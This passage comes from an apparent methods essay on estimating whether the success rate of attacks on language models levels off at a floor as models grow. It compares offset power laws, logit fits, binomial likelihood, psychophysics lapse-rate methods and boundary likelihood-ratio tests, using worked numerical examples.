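| 4% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 4.2% |
| 6% | 0.69 | 2.66 | 6.1% |

Every floor in the table lies within the 95% interval. The misfit reaches the interval's cutoff of 3.84 only at a floor of about 6.6%. That is higher than the rate measured at the largest model, but it still fits because the true rate there could be higher than the measurement. The data put a loose upper limit on the floor and don't rule out a floor of zero.

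The floor's profile has a clear minimum, whereas a completely flat profile would indicate structural non-identifiability. But the profile stays far below the threshold as the floor decreases to zero. Raue and colleagues work with the logarithms of positive parameters, which puts zero infinitely far away, so this floor is practically non-identifiable by their definition.

Raue and colleagues warn against judging this from the standard errors that fitting software usually reports. Those errors are calculated from the curvature of the misfit at its minimum, as if the misfit kept rising along a parabola, so the resulting interval is always finite for a structurally identifiable parameter. In a cell-signalling example, they estimated the rate at which a protein complex enters the nucleus. The curvature method put the upper limit at about four times the estimate, but the profile showed that the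 data did not impose an upper limit. For the running example, the curvature method gives a floor of 2% plus or minus 6.2 points, so much of the interval is negative.

The refitted curves can also help us choose where to measure next. Raue and colleagues recommend finding the conditions where the curves along a profile differ most. In the table, the predictions at x = 10,000 differ by a factor of eight, although the curves nearly coincide at the sizes already tested.

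*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applies a related idea to training losses. Its algorithm finds the range of predictions among all fits whose misfit is close to the best possible, rather than varying one parameter. On synthetic data, two fits with misfits within 1% of the optimum differed 74.6-fold in their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the range of the data. In refits of four published sets of training runs, the corresponding difference ranged from 14-fold to 146-fold among curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. Part of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's misfit was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Better optimisation would not remove the problem, though, because both fits in the synthetic example were already within 1% of the optimum. The 1% tolerance is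 a choice and, unlike the threshold of 3.84, doesn't correspond to a confidence level.

### If the curve need not be a power law

All of this assumes that the true curve is an offset power law. If an analyst assumes only that attack success never rises as models grow, even perfect measurements of 42%, 14.65% and 6% allow any floor from zero to 6%. The curve could level off immediately after the last measured size or continue down to zero.

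Ignatov states this as a general result. Given noiseless observations and monotonic decay alone, the possible floors run from zero to the lowest observed rate. Measuring a larger model with a lower success rate brings the top of this range down, but the bottom stays at zero however many models the analyst adds. In the terms of Raue and colleagues, the problem has become structural. (With noisy data, as the 6.6% limit in the example illustrates, even the lowest observed rate is not a strict upper limit.)

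Ignatov's theory narrows the range with a stronger assumption, that the curve is completely monotone in ln N. This means that the curve falls, its fall slows down, the slowing itself slows down, and so on through all the derivatives. A classical theorem shows that such curves are exactly the mixtures of pure power laws with positive weights. For attack success, one can picture a mixture of test prompts that become harder to exploit at different rates as the model grows. Prompts with large exponents become hard to exploit quickly, those with small exponents do so slowly, and those with an exponent of zero make up the floor.

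Under this assumption the three-point formula gives the largest possible floor. The range for the running example shrinks from 0–6% to 0–2%, but it still includes zero. For example, the curve

p = 0.0405·x^(−0.1) + 0.3795·x^(−0.521)

has no floor, yet it matches all three measured rates to within rounding. At x = 10,000 it gives 1.9%, compared with 2.4% for the true curve. At a million it gives 1.0% instead of 2.0%, and it continues to fall towards zero. Its slow first term does the work of the floor within the measured range.

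Adding more sizes can rule out this curve, but a curve with a slower-decaying term can still fit. Ignatov shows that replacing the floor with a component whose exponent is small enough changes the rates in the measured range by less than any chosen amount. As a rough guide, he treats a component as equivalent to a floor if its exponent is smaller than the relative measurement error divided by the log range. In the running example, the relative error is 18% at the largest model and the log range is 4.6, so the cut-off is about 0.04. A component with that exponent takes between seven and eight decades of scale to halve.

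He also proves that a mixture of at most m power laws can reproduce any m measured rates on a completely monotone curve. A test to distinguish a continuous spread of components from a finite number would therefore detect a real spread no more often than it falsely reported one. Noiseless measurements at infinitely many sizes crowded into part of the range would uniquely determine the mixture and its floor, but no experiment can supply them.

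Complete monotonicity may not hold. Ignatov checked 117 published curves plotting ordinary test error against various resources, and 24 failed his diagnostic for it. Attack success curves may fail more often. In the spam results of Howe and colleagues, attack success rose over part of the range. Any curve that starts near 100% and follows a straight line on the logit scale also breaks the condition, because its fall speeds up until it reaches 50%.

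### What an assumed shape buys

For the same three noiseless rates, monotonic decay allows any floor up to 6%, complete monotonicity allows any floor up to 2%, and the offset power law gives exactly 2%. The power law gives a single value only because it assumes that everything except the floor decays with a single exponent.

Ignatov borrows another three-parameter formula from survival analysis. In this formula, the logarithm of the rate, rather than the rate itself, approaches its limit as an offset power law. Fitted to 42%, 14.65% and 6%, it passes through all three points and levels off at 0.04%, about a fiftieth of the offset power law's floor. On the 117 curves, he repeatedly left out one interior measurement and predicted it from the rest. The median relative error was 2.57% for the survival formula and 2.60% for the offset power law, so accuracy within the measured range gave no reason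 to prefer either formula's limit.

An offset can still improve forecasts over a modest distance. When Ignatov fitted the first two-thirds of each curve and predicted the last third, the typical error was about 8% for the offset power law and 23% for the pure power law. But a simple log-linear baseline did as well as the offset power law, so the better forecasts are not evidence that the fitted limit is right. His simulations also give reason to doubt the limit, because fitting the offset power law produced floors on curves that have none.

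With precise enough data, researchers can at least compare the assumed shape with alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted their training losses with a power law and an exponential decay, each with an offset. For loss as a function of model size, the power law's mean squared error was 5 to 100 times smaller in all but one case. Because both formulas include an offset, this comparison tests the form of the decay but not whether there is a floor.

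Refitting the curve against a different horizontal axis provides another check. For models tested on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, Ignatov fitted the offset power law once against parameter count and twice against latency, the time a model takes to respond. The fitted floors on the error rate were 8.5%, 11.2% and 12.4%, and no single value lay inside all three 90% intervals. If the fitted floor measured mistakes that no model could avoid, it should not depend on the axis. Ignatov recommends reporting a fitted floor together with the range of measurements used to fit it.

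## What happens to the estimates when the wrong formula is fitted?

An analyst can fit a pure power law to a curve that has a floor, or an offset power law to a curve that has none. Nearly all the evidence on how much harm these mistakes do comes from scaling curves for a classifier's error rate or a language model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word), not from attack success curves. The algebra applies to attack success too because the formulas are the same, but the reasons to expect a floor don't. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect language model would have some loss. There is no comparable argument that attack success must have a floor.

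### Leaving out a floor that exists

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments), against model size with and without an offset. Leaving out the offset cut the exponent nearly in half and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger.

The fitted exponent comes out too small because a straight line on log-log axes has only one slope, which averages the slopes along the true curve. The true slope is α·(1 − f), where f is the floor's share of the loss, so it is below α everywhere and shrinks as f grows. If the fitted exponent is half of α, the floor makes up about half of the loss over the measured range.

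In the running example, the floor's share was only 5% to 33%, and the straight line's exponent was 0.42 instead of 0.50. If the analyst had measured the same curve at x = 100, 1,000 and 10,000, where the share rises to 83%, the exponent would have been 0.20. Two studies of the same attack could therefore report very different exponents just because one tested larger models.

Published fits of loss against training compute show this kind of gap. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all studies that leave out the offset report an exponent of about 0.05. The best-known fit with an offset comes from the Chinchilla study (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which trained more than 400 language models. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted that study's data and got a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178 for the part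 that decays. The two exponents are consistent if the floor makes up about 72% of the loss, which happens at a loss near 2.5. The refitted formula gives about that loss for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

The way compute is counted can also affect which formula fits better. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares a pure power law with an offset one on two versions of the compute axis. The offset formula fits better when the axis counts all compute, and the pure power law fits better when it leaves out embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters. Counting them moves the smallest models to the right, closer to the others, which makes the curve steeper at that end and more like one with a floor. An attack success curve that includes very small models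 could bend for the same reason.

The tenfold difference in misfit is good evidence that the Pythia losses don't follow a straight line. It is weaker evidence for a floor, because a curve can also bend by decaying more and more slowly towards zero.

### Fitting a floor that does not exist

Ignatov simulated curves that decay more slowly than any power law but have no floor, and then fitted an offset power law to them. His curves have the form

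y = exp(−[a·ln(N/N₀)]^β)

where y is the error rate, scaled so that guessing gives 1, N₀ is the scale at which a model does no better than guessing, and a sets the speed. The shape parameter β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 the formula reduces to (N/N₀)^(−a), a pure power law. Below 1, the curve flattens on log-log axes but still falls to zero. With a = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the error rate is 22% after one decade of scale and reaches the square of that, 4.8%, after four decades. A pure power law would get from 22% to 4.8% by the end of the second decade.

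Each simulated curve had a true floor of zero and 11 points with 2% noise, spread over 5.1 natural-log units of scale (about 2.2 decades).

| Shape parameter β | Fitted floor as a share of the lowest measured error |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 53% |
| 0.60 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

The offset power law has no parameter for β, so it can match a gradual slowdown only with a positive E. Ignatov concludes that a fitted floor describes the curve's shape within the measured range. More data over a longer range did not remove the false floor. With 22 points over about 3.5 decades, its share at β = 0.6 was 52%, slightly higher than over the shorter range.

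To see how fitting the wrong formula affects forecasts, suppose an analyst measures the β = 0.5 curve without error at x = 10, 100 and 1,000, then fits both formulas.

| Relative size x | True curve (no floor) | Pure power law | Offset power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.9% | 21.4% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| 100,000 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 3.9% |

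The offset power law passes through all three measurements and has a floor of 3.7%, but the true curve drops below that level before x = 100,000. The fitted exponent is also wrong, this time too high, at 0.36 compared with the true curve's log-log slope of 0.23 at x = 100. The offset power law fits the measurements better than the pure power law but is no more accurate outside their range. At x = 10 million, it predicts more than twice the true rate, while the pure power law predicts less than half of it.

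Measuring larger models can reveal that a fitted floor is false. On this curve, the same three-point fit gives a floor of 1.2% for measurements from 1,000 to 100,000, and 0.5% for measurements from 100,000 to ten million. If the curve were an offset power law, every range would give the same floor apart from noise. But noise in a three-point estimate can easily be larger than these differences, so a falling series of fitted floors only suggests that the floor is false unless the measurements are very precise.

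### What 117 published curves have in common

Ignatov fitted the offset power law to 117 published error curves from fields including image recognition, materials science and medicine. The median floor was 96% of the lowest measured error, and in 65 of the curves the best model was within about 10% of the fitted floor. Taken at face value, these fits mean that adding more of the same resource would barely reduce the error on most of these benchmarks.

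His simulation gives the same 96% fitted share at β = 0.10 with no floor. The published curves may still have a floor, but a high fitted share isn't evidence for one, because it would appear with or without a floor.

The distinction between a floor and slow decay matters more when β is larger. At β = 0.10, doubling the number of decades since N₀ lowers an error rate of 10% only to 8.5%, so for most planning purposes the curve can be treated as having a floor. At β = 0.5, the fitted floor is still about half of the lowest measured error, but the true curve would continue to fall substantially. A developer who believed that floor would stop scaling too early.

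Some of ImageNet's test images have wrong labels, so even a perfect classifier would be scored as making some errors. Ignatov's fitted floors for ImageNet are 1.4 to 2.1 times an earlier estimate of the share of mislabeled images, so label errors alone cannot explain them.

Fitting the wrong formula can also make a real floor look too low. In another simulation, Ignatov fitted an offset power law to curves that reach a true floor more abruptly than that formula can, and the fitted floor was 78% of the true value. These curves are not completely monotone. If a curve is completely monotone, the fitted floor can only be too high. Attack success curves that start near 100% are not completely monotone, so their fitted floors could be too high or too low.

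An offset fit estimates the floor reliably only if the rest of the curve decays as a single power law. There is particular reason to doubt this for attack success, because a test set mixes different prompts, and an average of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law.

### An extra exponent that nearly removes the floor

The same thing happens with real training runs. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size N, a term for the amount of training data D, and a floor. *Skaling* raises the sum of the first two terms to a power k before adding the floor:

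L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^δ)^k

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. The Meta researchers fitted both formulas to Farseer, a large published set of runs. The new formula gave k = 0.41 and lowered the estimated floor from 0.45 to 0.03. On the researchers' own set of runs, it lowered the floor from 1.75 to 1.14. For models larger than any used in the fit, the new formula's average prediction error on the Farseer data was 0.47%, compared with 1.48% for the Chinchilla formula.

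As in the simulation, the lower floor comes with slower decay. With unlimited data, the new formula's loss falls towards its floor with an exponent of α·k, which is 0.13 on the Farseer runs. The Chinchilla formula's exponent for model size is 0.27 on the same runs.

None of the researchers' runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they do not take the near-zero floor to mean that loss can vanish. They write that "the data fix the total loss but not this split" between decay and floor. On two other data sets, where k was closer to 1, the floor hardly changed (from 0.65 to 0.60 and from 1.91 to 1.85).

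The usual error bars don't include the uncertainty from the choice of formula. When the researchers refitted each formula to five different subsets of the Farseer runs, the floor varied by only 0.01 to 0.02, but changing the formula moved it by 0.42. Resampling measures how much an estimate depends on which runs are in the data, for a fixed formula. An analyst who resamples test prompts or models can therefore get a narrow interval around a floor that a different formula would nearly eliminate.

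An accurate forecast also doesn't show that a fit has divided the total correctly between the floor and the decaying term. OpenAI fitted an offset power law to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. This confirmed only the total loss at one larger scale.

### Four formulas tested beyond their data

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) traces the use of the offset power law for neural networks back to 1994. For a long time, researchers mostly judged such formulas by how well they fitted the points already measured. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues for judging them by how well they extrapolate instead, and compares four formulas for the error or loss y after training on x examples.

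They fitted each formula to the lower part of a curve and predicted the upper part. The table gives the range of prediction errors over five translation models and five language models, in natural-log units, where 0.01 is about 1%.

| Formula | Limit as x grows | Error, translation | Error, language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: y = A·x^(−α) | 0 | 0.17–0.26 | 0.015–0.023 |
| M2: y = E + A·x^(−α) | E | 0.013–0.056 | 0.0006–0.0019 |
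| M3: y = A·(1/x + g)^α | A·g^α | 0.016–0.089 | 0.0007–0.0052 |
| M4: (y − E)/(y₀ − y)^s = A·x^(−α) | E | 0.010–0.030 | 0.0003–0.0019 |

M1 is the pure power law, and M2 is the offset power law. M3 behaves like a pure power law while x is small and levels off once 1/x is much smaller than the constant g. M4, which the researchers introduced, also has an upper limit y₀, the score from random guessing, and an exponent s that controls how the curve leaves that limit. When s = 0, M4 reduces to M2.

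The pure power law did far worse than the other three on both kinds of task. M4 was the most accurate in over 70% of the 72 image-classification tasks and in four of the five translation tasks. But on ten BIG-Bench language tasks, adding an offset to the pure power law made almost no difference. M3 and M4 did better there, though the researchers note that the curves were noisy.

These tests extended only to twice the scale of the data used for fitting. They are good evidence that the pure power law was wrong for most of these curves, but they provide little evidence about limits, since formulas with quite different limits can agree closely over that range.

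For one of the image-classification curves, a good fit did little to pin down the exponent or the floor. The curve looked straight on log-log axes, and offset power laws with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 all matched it almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fit the measured points best, but 0.40, which goes with a higher floor, best predicted later points.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried a problem with a known floor. They trained a simple classifier to separate points on a 100-dimensional sphere into two classes, after flipping each label with a probability of 20%, so no classifier could get its error rate on these labels below 20%. The error rate stayed near that of random guessing with little data, then dropped quickly, and finally approached 20% as a power law. The offset power law extrapolated accurately only if the researchers discarded the data from before this last stage,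 while M4 extrapolated accurately with every cut-off they tried.

If an attack almost always succeeds against the smallest models, its success curve can have the same early plateau, but near 100% instead of near guessing. Fitting an offset power law to the whole curve would then distort the estimated floor, even if the later decline were a perfect power law. M4 can represent the plateau, and with y₀ = 100% and s = 1 it is exactly a straight line on the logit scale with a floor added. If s is not fixed in advance, M4 has one more parameter to estimate.

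Later researchers have gone further in the same direction. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* tests a formula whose slope can change at several points on the data that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes both formulas as reasonably good predictors, but describes single-valued extrapolations from them as inherently uncertain.

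### Errors in the fitting itself

Even with the formula settled, a published floor can be wrong because the software did not find the best fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the original Chinchilla study's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, set aside five outliers, and refitted the same formula to the rest. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 (standard error 0.03). The exponent for training data rose from 0.28 to 0.37, while the one for model size barely changed.

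A shift of 0.12 in the floor changes how much room for improvement remains, even though it is small compared with a loss of 2 or more. For a model with a loss of 2.0, the part that scaling could still remove falls from 0.31 to 0.18.

One of the original study's lead authors confirmed the cause. The fitting program had averaged the misfit over the data points instead of summing it, and the smaller number made the optimiser stop before it reached the best values. Rounding the exponents for publication made the printed formula fit even worse.

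The early stop also produced error bars that were much too narrow. The original study estimated uncertainty by refitting to resampled data, but in each refit the optimiser stopped almost where it had started, so the estimates hardly varied. For the exponent that determines how to divide compute between model size and data, the reported 80% interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide and calculated that the reported precision would have required roughly 600,000 training runs. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) decoded the figure with their own software and independently reproduced the correction to the interval.

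Starting the optimiser from many different points is a standard precaution, but it doesn't guarantee finding the best fit. For losses published with the Llama 3 models, Mlodozeniec and Frei found a better fit from a grid of 32 starting points than from a grid of 3,125. An analyst who reports a floor on attack success can guard against a poor fit by publishing the measured rates with it, so that others can refit them without reading numbers off a plot.

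## Does fitting on the logit scale make a floor easier to see?

A power law has no upper limit, so it can predict a success rate above 100%. The straight log-log line fitted to the running example predicts an attack success rate of 108% for a model a tenth of the smallest size tested. A straight line on the logit scale always gives a rate between 0 and 100%, which is one reason to fit it, as Howe and colleagues did.

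Fitting on the logit scale also makes errors at small rates count for far more. An error of one percentage point is half of a 2% rate but only a fiftieth of a 50% rate, yet least squares on the raw rates treats the two errors alike. However, the logit scale also magnifies sampling noise at small rates. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of the logit is 0.28 at a rate of 50% and 1.01 at a rate of 2%, so a fit on this scale should give less weight to points near 0% or 100%.

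Neither advantage relates to floors. A straight line on the logit scale implies a success rate that tends to zero, because at low rates the line is close to a pure power law.

### Adding a floor to the logit line

A falling straight logit line has the formula p = σ(b − a·ln N), where N is the scale and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a rate. With a floor added, it becomes

p = E + (1 − E)·σ(b − a·ln N)

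We can read this as a test set in which a share E of the prompts succeeds against models of every size, while success on the rest follows a straight logit line. The factor 1 − E keeps the total from exceeding 100%. Rearranging gives

(p − E)/(1 − p) = e^b·N^(−a)

so the curve becomes a straight line on log-log axes if the analyst subtracts the right floor from the top of the odds.

Changing the assumed floor mainly changes the slope a needed to match the curve. To match the running example's level and slope at x = 10, a must be 0.51 with a floor of zero, 0.57 with a floor of 2% and 0.67 with a floor of 4%, while b only moves from −0.60 to −0.54. All three curves have the same level and slope at that point, so the evidence for a floor again lies in the curvature.

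### The same data bend differently on different axes

The second difference measures how much a curve bends across three equally spaced sizes. It equals the first value plus the third, minus twice the middle one. It is zero for a straight line and positive for a falling curve that flattens. The table compares four curves that all pass through 42% at x = 1 and 6% at x = 100.

| Curve | Rate at x = 10 | Bend on log-log axes | Bend on the logit scale |
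|---|---|---|---|
| Straight logit line, no floor | 17.7% | −0.22 | 0 |
| p = 1 − exp(−A·N^(−α)), no floor | 16.8% | −0.11 | +0.13 |
| Pure power law, no floor | 15.9% | 0 | +0.26 |
| Running example, floor of 2% | 14.6% | +0.16 | +0.45 |

On the logit scale, a pure power law flattens as if it were approaching a floor. Its slope is −α/(1 − p), so its steepness falls from 1.7α at a success rate of 42% to about α once the rate is small. More than half of the running example's bend of 0.45 would appear even without a floor.

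The formula in the second row also stays between 0 and 100%. It would apply if an attack succeeded whenever it hit at least one of many independent weaknesses, and the expected number of weaknesses fell as a power law. So the need to keep rates below 100% is not enough reason to choose the logit line, and the alternatives bend by different amounts.

If an analyst fits the logit curve with a floor to three points on a pure power law, the fitted floor equals the square of the middle rate. For rates of 42.0%, 15.9% and 6.0%, that is 2.5%, which is higher than the real floor in the running example. Both curves pass exactly through the three points:

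| Relative size x | Pure power law | Logit curve with a floor of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 100 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 2.5% |

Testing sizes in between would not help much. The curves differ by 0.8 percentage points halfway between the first two sizes on the logarithmic axis, and by 0.3 halfway between the last two.

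The table also works in the other direction. If the logit curve with a floor is the true one, an analyst who plots these rates on log-log axes sees a perfectly straight line and concludes that there is no floor. The downward slope of that curve on log-log axes is

a·(1 − E/p)·(1 − p)/(1 − E)

As the success rate p falls from near 100%, the factor 1 − p grows and steepens the curve, while the factor 1 − E/p shrinks and flattens it. The two effects balance where p equals the square root of the floor E, which is about 14% for a floor of 2% and 10% for a floor of 1%. Measurements centred on that rate look straight, and the flattening is visible only at rates well below it.

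Fitting on the logit scale can also misestimate the height of a real floor. The logit curve with a floor, fitted to the running example's exact rates, gives E = 3.6% when the true value is 2%. It predicts a rate of 3.7% at x = 10,000, where the true rate is 2.4%.

### A cheap test of the wrong question

The running example bends more on the logit scale, so a straight line is easier to reject there. With three model sizes spanning a factor of 100, an 80% chance of detecting the bend with a one-sided test at the 5% level takes about 1,600 prompts per size if the test is against a straight logit line, and about 9,700 if it is against a pure power law.

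Needing fewer prompts to reject the straight logit line does not make a floor easier to detect. Suppose the true rates follow the pure power law, with no floor. The same test rejects the straight logit line about 42% of the time with 1,600 prompts per size, and about 97% of the time with 9,700. These rejections are correct, because the logit line is the wrong formula, but they are not evidence for a floor. Evidence for a floor always depends on which zero-floor formula the analyst compares it with, so a convincing case has to reject every plausible one. In this example, the pure power law is harder to reject than the logit line.

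The choice of scale matters less at lower rates, because the logit of p differs from ln p only by −ln(1 − p), which is roughly p when p is small. If the researcher measures the running example at x = 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead, the bend is 0.30 on log-log axes and 0.32 on the logit scale. A pure power law through the same end points would bend by less than 0.01 on the logit scale. Both tests then need between 11,000 and 12,000 prompts per size, so using the logit scale saves almost no prompts. However, a rejection means nearly the same thing on either scale.

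### When no attack succeeds

A measured attack success rate of zero has no finite logit, so the point cannot go on the plot or into an ordinary least-squares fit. Dropping such points would remove the most robust models and make the curve look flatter than it is.

The usual fix is to replace zero with a small positive number. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) use 1/(2n) for n trials in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, the published version of their study of the gap between attacker and target. They test 50 harmful requests per attacker-target pair, so zero successes count as 1%. With 500 requests, zero successes would count as 0.1%, and the logit would fall from −4.6 to −6.9 even though no attack succeeded in either case.

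On a curve plotted against model size, this substitution could create a floor or hide one. If the five largest models each resist all 50 attacks, the corrected points form a horizontal row at 1%, and a least-squares fit may well show a floor there. A single zero can instead make a real floor harder to see. In the running example, the true rate at x = 1,000 is 3.3%, but a test with 50 prompts would still give no successes about 19% of the time. Entering that result as 1% pulls the end of the fitted curve down.

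Panfilov and colleagues also assume that the logits scatter around each target's line with the same standard deviation at every success rate. This is reasonable if most of the scatter comes from differences between attackers. If most of it comes from sampling, the fit gives too much weight to rates based on one or two successes.

Binomial likelihood avoids the substitution. For s successes in n independent trials, the logarithm of the likelihood of a predicted rate p is, apart from a constant,

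s·ln p + (n − s)·ln(1 − p)

The analyst picks the parameters that maximize the binomial log-likelihood summed over all models. The curve can still be a straight line on the logit scale, with or without a floor, but the fit uses the counts rather than the logits of measured rates. For a model with no successes, the log-likelihood term reduces to n·ln(1 − p), which is finite for any predicted rate below 100%. Zero successes in 50 trials then count as mild evidence for a low rate. The five resistant models had no successes in 250 trials combined, which is compatible with a floor of zero and rules out floors above about 1.2% at the 95% level.

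The method assumes that sampling is the only source of noise. If models trained the same way differ in their true rates, the points scatter more than the binomial formula predicts, and the interval for the floor is too narrow.

### What psychologists learned from lapses

Experimenters in psychology have long had to fit S-shaped curves whose upper limit they do not know. A psychometric function gives the probability that a person responds correctly to a stimulus of strength x, such as a pattern with a given contrast. Wichmann and Hill (2001) write it as

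ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·F(x)

where F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, γ is the rate of correct guesses, and λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that people make however strong the stimulus is. They may have blinked, for example. If γ is zero, ψ is the share of attacks that fail and x is ln N, this is the logit curve with a floor, with λ in the place of E.

Many experimenters fixed the lapse rate, λ, at zero, and Wichmann and Hill show that a single lapse can then make the fitted curve much shallower. Their hypothetical observer completes six blocks of about 50 two-alternative trials and makes no errors in the block with the strongest stimulus. The fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its midpoint. If the observer instead blinks on the last trial and guesses wrongly, the score in that block drops from 100% to 98%. The slope then falls to 0.560 if λ is fixed at zero, but is 1.062 if λ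 is free to vary, with an estimated lapse rate of 1.4%.

The binomial likelihood causes this sensitivity. A curve that has almost reached 100% gives an error a probability close to zero, so a single error greatly lowers the log-likelihood. If the upper limit is fixed, the fit can only accommodate the error by making the whole curve shallower. Similarly, a stray successful attack on the largest model would make an attack success curve fitted without a floor decay more slowly at every size.

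Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 experiments with lapse rates from 0 to 5%, placing the stimuli in seven ways. Fixing λ at zero lowered the typical estimated slope by up to 30%, and the bias was greatest when some stimuli were strong enough for near-perfect performance. Adding trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so the true slope often lay outside them. Fixing λ at a small positive number worked only if that number was within about one percentage point of the true lapse rate.

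They recommend estimating the lapse rate λ, but only between 0 and 6%, partly because a fit can produce a misleadingly large λ if no stimulus was strong enough to bring performance near its limit. In their simulations, this made the estimates of slope and threshold almost unbiased with 480 or more trials. The estimates of λ remained poor, but this didn't concern them because psychologists are rarely interested in lapses themselves. For attack success, estimating the floor accurately matters more than estimating the slope or threshold, because the question is about the floor.

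Even the benefit to the other parameters is disputed. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins describes a 2012 attempt to replicate the result. He found systematic bias in thresholds and slopes even with λ free, especially when an adaptive procedure had chosen the stimuli. Freeing λ could make the bias worse if that procedure had not been designed to measure the lapse rate.

*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a Palamedes Toolbox guide for users of curve-fitting software, gives the example closest to the problem of a floor. It simulates an observer whose true lapse rate is zero, with 600 trials at each of five stimulus strengths. Performance rises from 61.5% to 85.2%, so the data stop well short of the upper limit. The most probable combination of parameters has a lapse rate of 6.6%, even though the fitted formula is the correct one. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6% and 10% are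 nearly identical within the tested range and separate only beyond it. The 3,000 trials narrow the plausible range for the lapse rate only slightly from the range assumed before the experiment.

*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study that fits such curves to choices about flashes and beeps, does not assume that errors on the easiest stimuli are lapses, because they could also come from testing too narrow a range of stimuli. Likewise, an attack that still succeeds against the largest model tested does not prove that there is a floor.

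These remedies only partly carry over to attack success curves. Palamedes Toolbox recommends including trials so easy that any error must be a lapse. The equivalent would be testing a model so large that only the floor remained, but such a model is harder to produce than a brighter stimulus. Another remedy is to estimate a single lapse rate from several experiments, because lapses are assumed not to depend on the stimulus. There is no similar reason to expect different attacks to share a floor.

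Pooling data may still help to identify the curve's shape. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* combines data across people, and in its simulations, model comparison picked the correct one of two S-shaped formulas 91% of the time. An analyst could similarly pool data from many attacks on one family of models, letting each attack have its own floor, but would have to assume that all the curves share a shape.

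Prior assumptions can also limit the fitted floor. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eye tests, restricts the lapse rate to between 0 and 1%, which is sensible for a nuisance parameter. With the same restriction on an attack success curve, no fitted floor could exceed 1%, whatever the data.

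## Can a statistical test or information criterion choose between the two?

A pure power law is an offset power law with E = 0, so an analyst can choose between them by testing whether E is zero. The analyst can also score each formula using information criteria, held-out prediction or Bayesian comparison. With only five to ten model sizes, these methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

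### Testing for a floor of zero

The likelihood ratio test compares how well the two formulas fit. If the analyst knows the noise in each measured rate, the test statistic is approximately the misfit of the best curve with E = 0 minus the misfit of the best curve with E ≥ 0. In most tests of a single parameter, the analyst rejects the simpler formula at the 5% level if the statistic is above 3.84. For a floor, the threshold is 2.71 because E cannot be negative, which puts zero on the boundary of its allowed range.

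To see why, suppose the true curve has no floor. About half the time, noise bends the measured points so that a negative E would fit best. The fit then stops at E = 0, both formulas give the same curve, and the statistic is exactly zero. The other half of the time, the statistic follows its usual distribution, chi-squared with one degree of freedom. False positives come only from that half, so the right threshold for a 5% test is 2.71, which a chi-squared variable exceeds 10% of the time. An analyst who uses 3.84 is testing at the 2.5% level and will miss more real floors.

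Self and Liang (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests*, proved this for formulas with several parameters, extending a 1954 result by Herman Chernoff. Their proof covers the case where the one tested parameter is on its boundary and the others, here A and α, are well inside their ranges. In an example from the lecture notes *Non-standard inference*, ten measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a mean of 0.65. The p-value for a true mean of zero is 4% if the true mean could have either sign, and 2% if it cannot be negative.

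Even with the correct threshold, the test has little power in a small study. In the running example, with three model sizes and 500 prompts each, the statistic is 0.32 when computed from the exact true rates. With sampling noise, it exceeds the correct threshold of 2.71 about 14% of the time and 3.84 about 8% of the time. The test would therefore miss the 2% floor in about six out of seven studies, even at the correct threshold.

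### When the 2.71 threshold is wrong

The threshold is derived for large samples, and six models are a small sample if the analyst has to estimate the noise from the scatter around the curve. With least squares on the logarithms of the rates, a threshold of 2.71 rejects a true pure power law about 14% of the time with six model sizes and 9% with ten. A one-sided t-test on E accounts for the uncertainty in the noise estimate and brings the false positive rate back to about 5%.

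Very slow decay causes a different problem. At α = 0 the term A·N^(−α) is a constant, so no data could separate it from E. *The asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic* (2025) points out that the boundary results require a positive definite Fisher information matrix, which roughly means that the data must carry some information about every combination of parameters. That condition fails at α = 0 and nearly fails when the attack success curve is almost flat. Self and Liang give a similar warning about any untested parameter that is close to its own boundary relative to how precisely the data can estimate it.

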